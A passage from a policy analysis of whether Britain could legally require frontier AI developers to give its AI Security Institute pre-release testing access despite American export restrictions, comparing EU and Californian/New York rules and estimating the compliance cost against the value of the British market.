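The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026. Four months is a short time to investigate a developer, let alone fine one and defend the decision in court. The European example is therefore good evidence that a dependent government can pass binding rules, but much weaker evidence about whether such a government can enforce them against a company that resists.

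The EU has already softened other parts of the Act. Jordamøn reports that in May 2026 the EU postponed enforcement deadlines but kept its system for scrutinising the most powerful models. The postponed rules cover uses such as AI in hiring. eTrade for all, a United Nations-led partnership on digital trade, sees a 16-month delay as a sign that European institutions were not ready to carry out their plans. In July 2025, European companies including Airbus and ASML had asked for a pause.

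American pressure may also have contributed to the EU's changes. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies in retaliation for EU digital rules. But the changes did little to free American frontier developers, if that was Washington's main aim.

Britain would find it harder to do the same alone. The EU's economy is roughly five times as large, and its members negotiate on trade together. European lawmakers also agreed the Act in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so they did not have to pass it under his threats. Even this stronger position did not protect EU customers from the June order.

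### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

Both states have faced federal pressure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to consider withholding some broadband funding from states that kept them. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

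American states have advantages that Britain lacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so they cannot easily escape Californian law. An export order against foreign nationals would not stop a developer from showing a model to American inspectors. The federal government can try to override a state law through Congress or the courts, but it cannot use export controls against California as it can against a foreign country.

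Neither state requires developers to hand over models for testing before release, so a British law requiring this would go further. Britain could copy the states' publication rules much more easily. A developer that has published a safety framework for California could send the same document to the British government with almost no extra work, and the American government would have little reason to treat a public document as a controlled export.

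### A British law requiring early access

Suppose Parliament required developers to give the AI Security Institute 30 days' access to any highly capable model before selling it in Britain. The law would also require them to publish a safety framework, give notice of the planned release and report serious incidents.

In normal conditions a developer could meet all these duties. It would let the institute's testers use the model over a secure connection, as it does now, so the institute would not need a copy of the weights. An American order like the one in June would block some of the duties but leave others intact:

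| Duty | Could the developer comply under an American ban on foreign access? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, particularly if California already requires one |
| Notify the institute of a planned release | Usually, since a release date reveals little about the technology |
| Report serious incidents in Britain | Probably, though it might need a licence to share technical details |
| Give British testers 30 days' access | No, unless the Commerce Department grants a licence |
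| Wait for the tests before selling in Britain | Yes, by keeping the model out of Britain |

If the export order and the British law conflicted, a developer would almost certainly follow the American order. Each deliberate violation of American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1m fine. The developer could obey both governments by not selling the model in Britain. But an order covering all foreigners would already have barred that sale, so the British law would not be the reason customers went without the model.

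Moving the tests to America would not help, because the June order also covered foreigners inside the United States. The American testing body could run Britain's tests using the institute's Inspect software and send the scores to London. This would probably reveal less sensitive information than direct access, but British ministers would have to trust another government's staff to run the tests properly.

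The law would harm Britain more if Washington let British customers buy a model but stopped British officials from testing it first. Something close to this may have happened in September. Anthropic and OpenAI released three models on 22 September, reportedly without British tests, and the institute's access returned around 11 October. If the hypothetical law had been in force and testing had started that day, British customers could not have bought the models until 10 November, 49 days after their release.

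The law might have prevented that delay. The White House had only made a request, and a developer with a British legal duty could have cited that duty as a reason to refuse. American officials could then have issued a formal order, but they would have needed a legal basis for it and would have had to defend it in court if someone sued. A statute would therefore give the institute some protection against informal pressure but little against a binding order.

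Parliament could let ministers waive the testing rule when American law made compliance impossible. British hospitals and businesses would then keep access to the model, but it would go untested by the institute just when the institute was most concerned about being shut out. If the law required ministers to publish every waiver, MPs would at least know when this had happened.

The law would also not cover models that developers never offer to British customers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations, so a rule tied to British sales would not have given the institute access. Parliament could try to require access to every frontier model in the world, but a company with no British sales to lose would have much less reason to cooperate.

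### What the British market is worth to a developer

A developer deciding whether to leave Britain would compare its profit there with the cost of the new duties. The following figures are assumptions because developers do not publish enough detail for a firm estimate.

Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of $50bn a year and 3 per cent of them are in Britain, close to Britain's share of the world economy. Its British sales are $1.5bn. If it keeps 20 per cent of that after the cost of serving those customers, it makes $300m a year from Britain.

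To comply with the law, it spends $30m on 60 specialists, at $500,000 each, and $20m on computing and legal work. The total of $50m is about 3 per cent of its British sales and a sixth of its British profit, so it would still make $250m a year by staying.

Waiting for tests would add to the cost. Suppose the developer releases four important models a year and loses 10 per cent of its British sales for a month each time. Its monthly British sales are $125m, so it would lose $12.5m in sales per release, or $50m a year. At a 20 per cent margin, that would reduce its profit by another $10m, to $240m.

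The cost could be much lower because European and Californian rules already require some of the same work. It could also be higher if the institute's tests regularly overran or a rival reached customers first. But this developer would gain by leaving only if the extra cost reached $300m a year, which is six times the assumed cost of the staff, computing and legal work.

A smaller developer with $500m in worldwide sales would make only $3m a year from Britain on the same assumptions, so it would leave rather than spend $50m on compliance. A developer would need about $8.3bn in worldwide sales for its British profit to cover that cost. Parliament could deal with this by applying the full testing duty only to the largest companies, or by accepting work that developers had already done for other governments. If either change cut the extra British cost to $5m, the break-even point would fall to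 about $830m in worldwide sales.

On these figures, Reynolds's fear of losing access is not a strong argument against modest duties on the largest developers if the companies themselves decide whether to serve Britain. The fear is harder to dismiss if Washington decides, because the Commerce Department would not bear the $300m loss from ordering a company to stop serving Britain.
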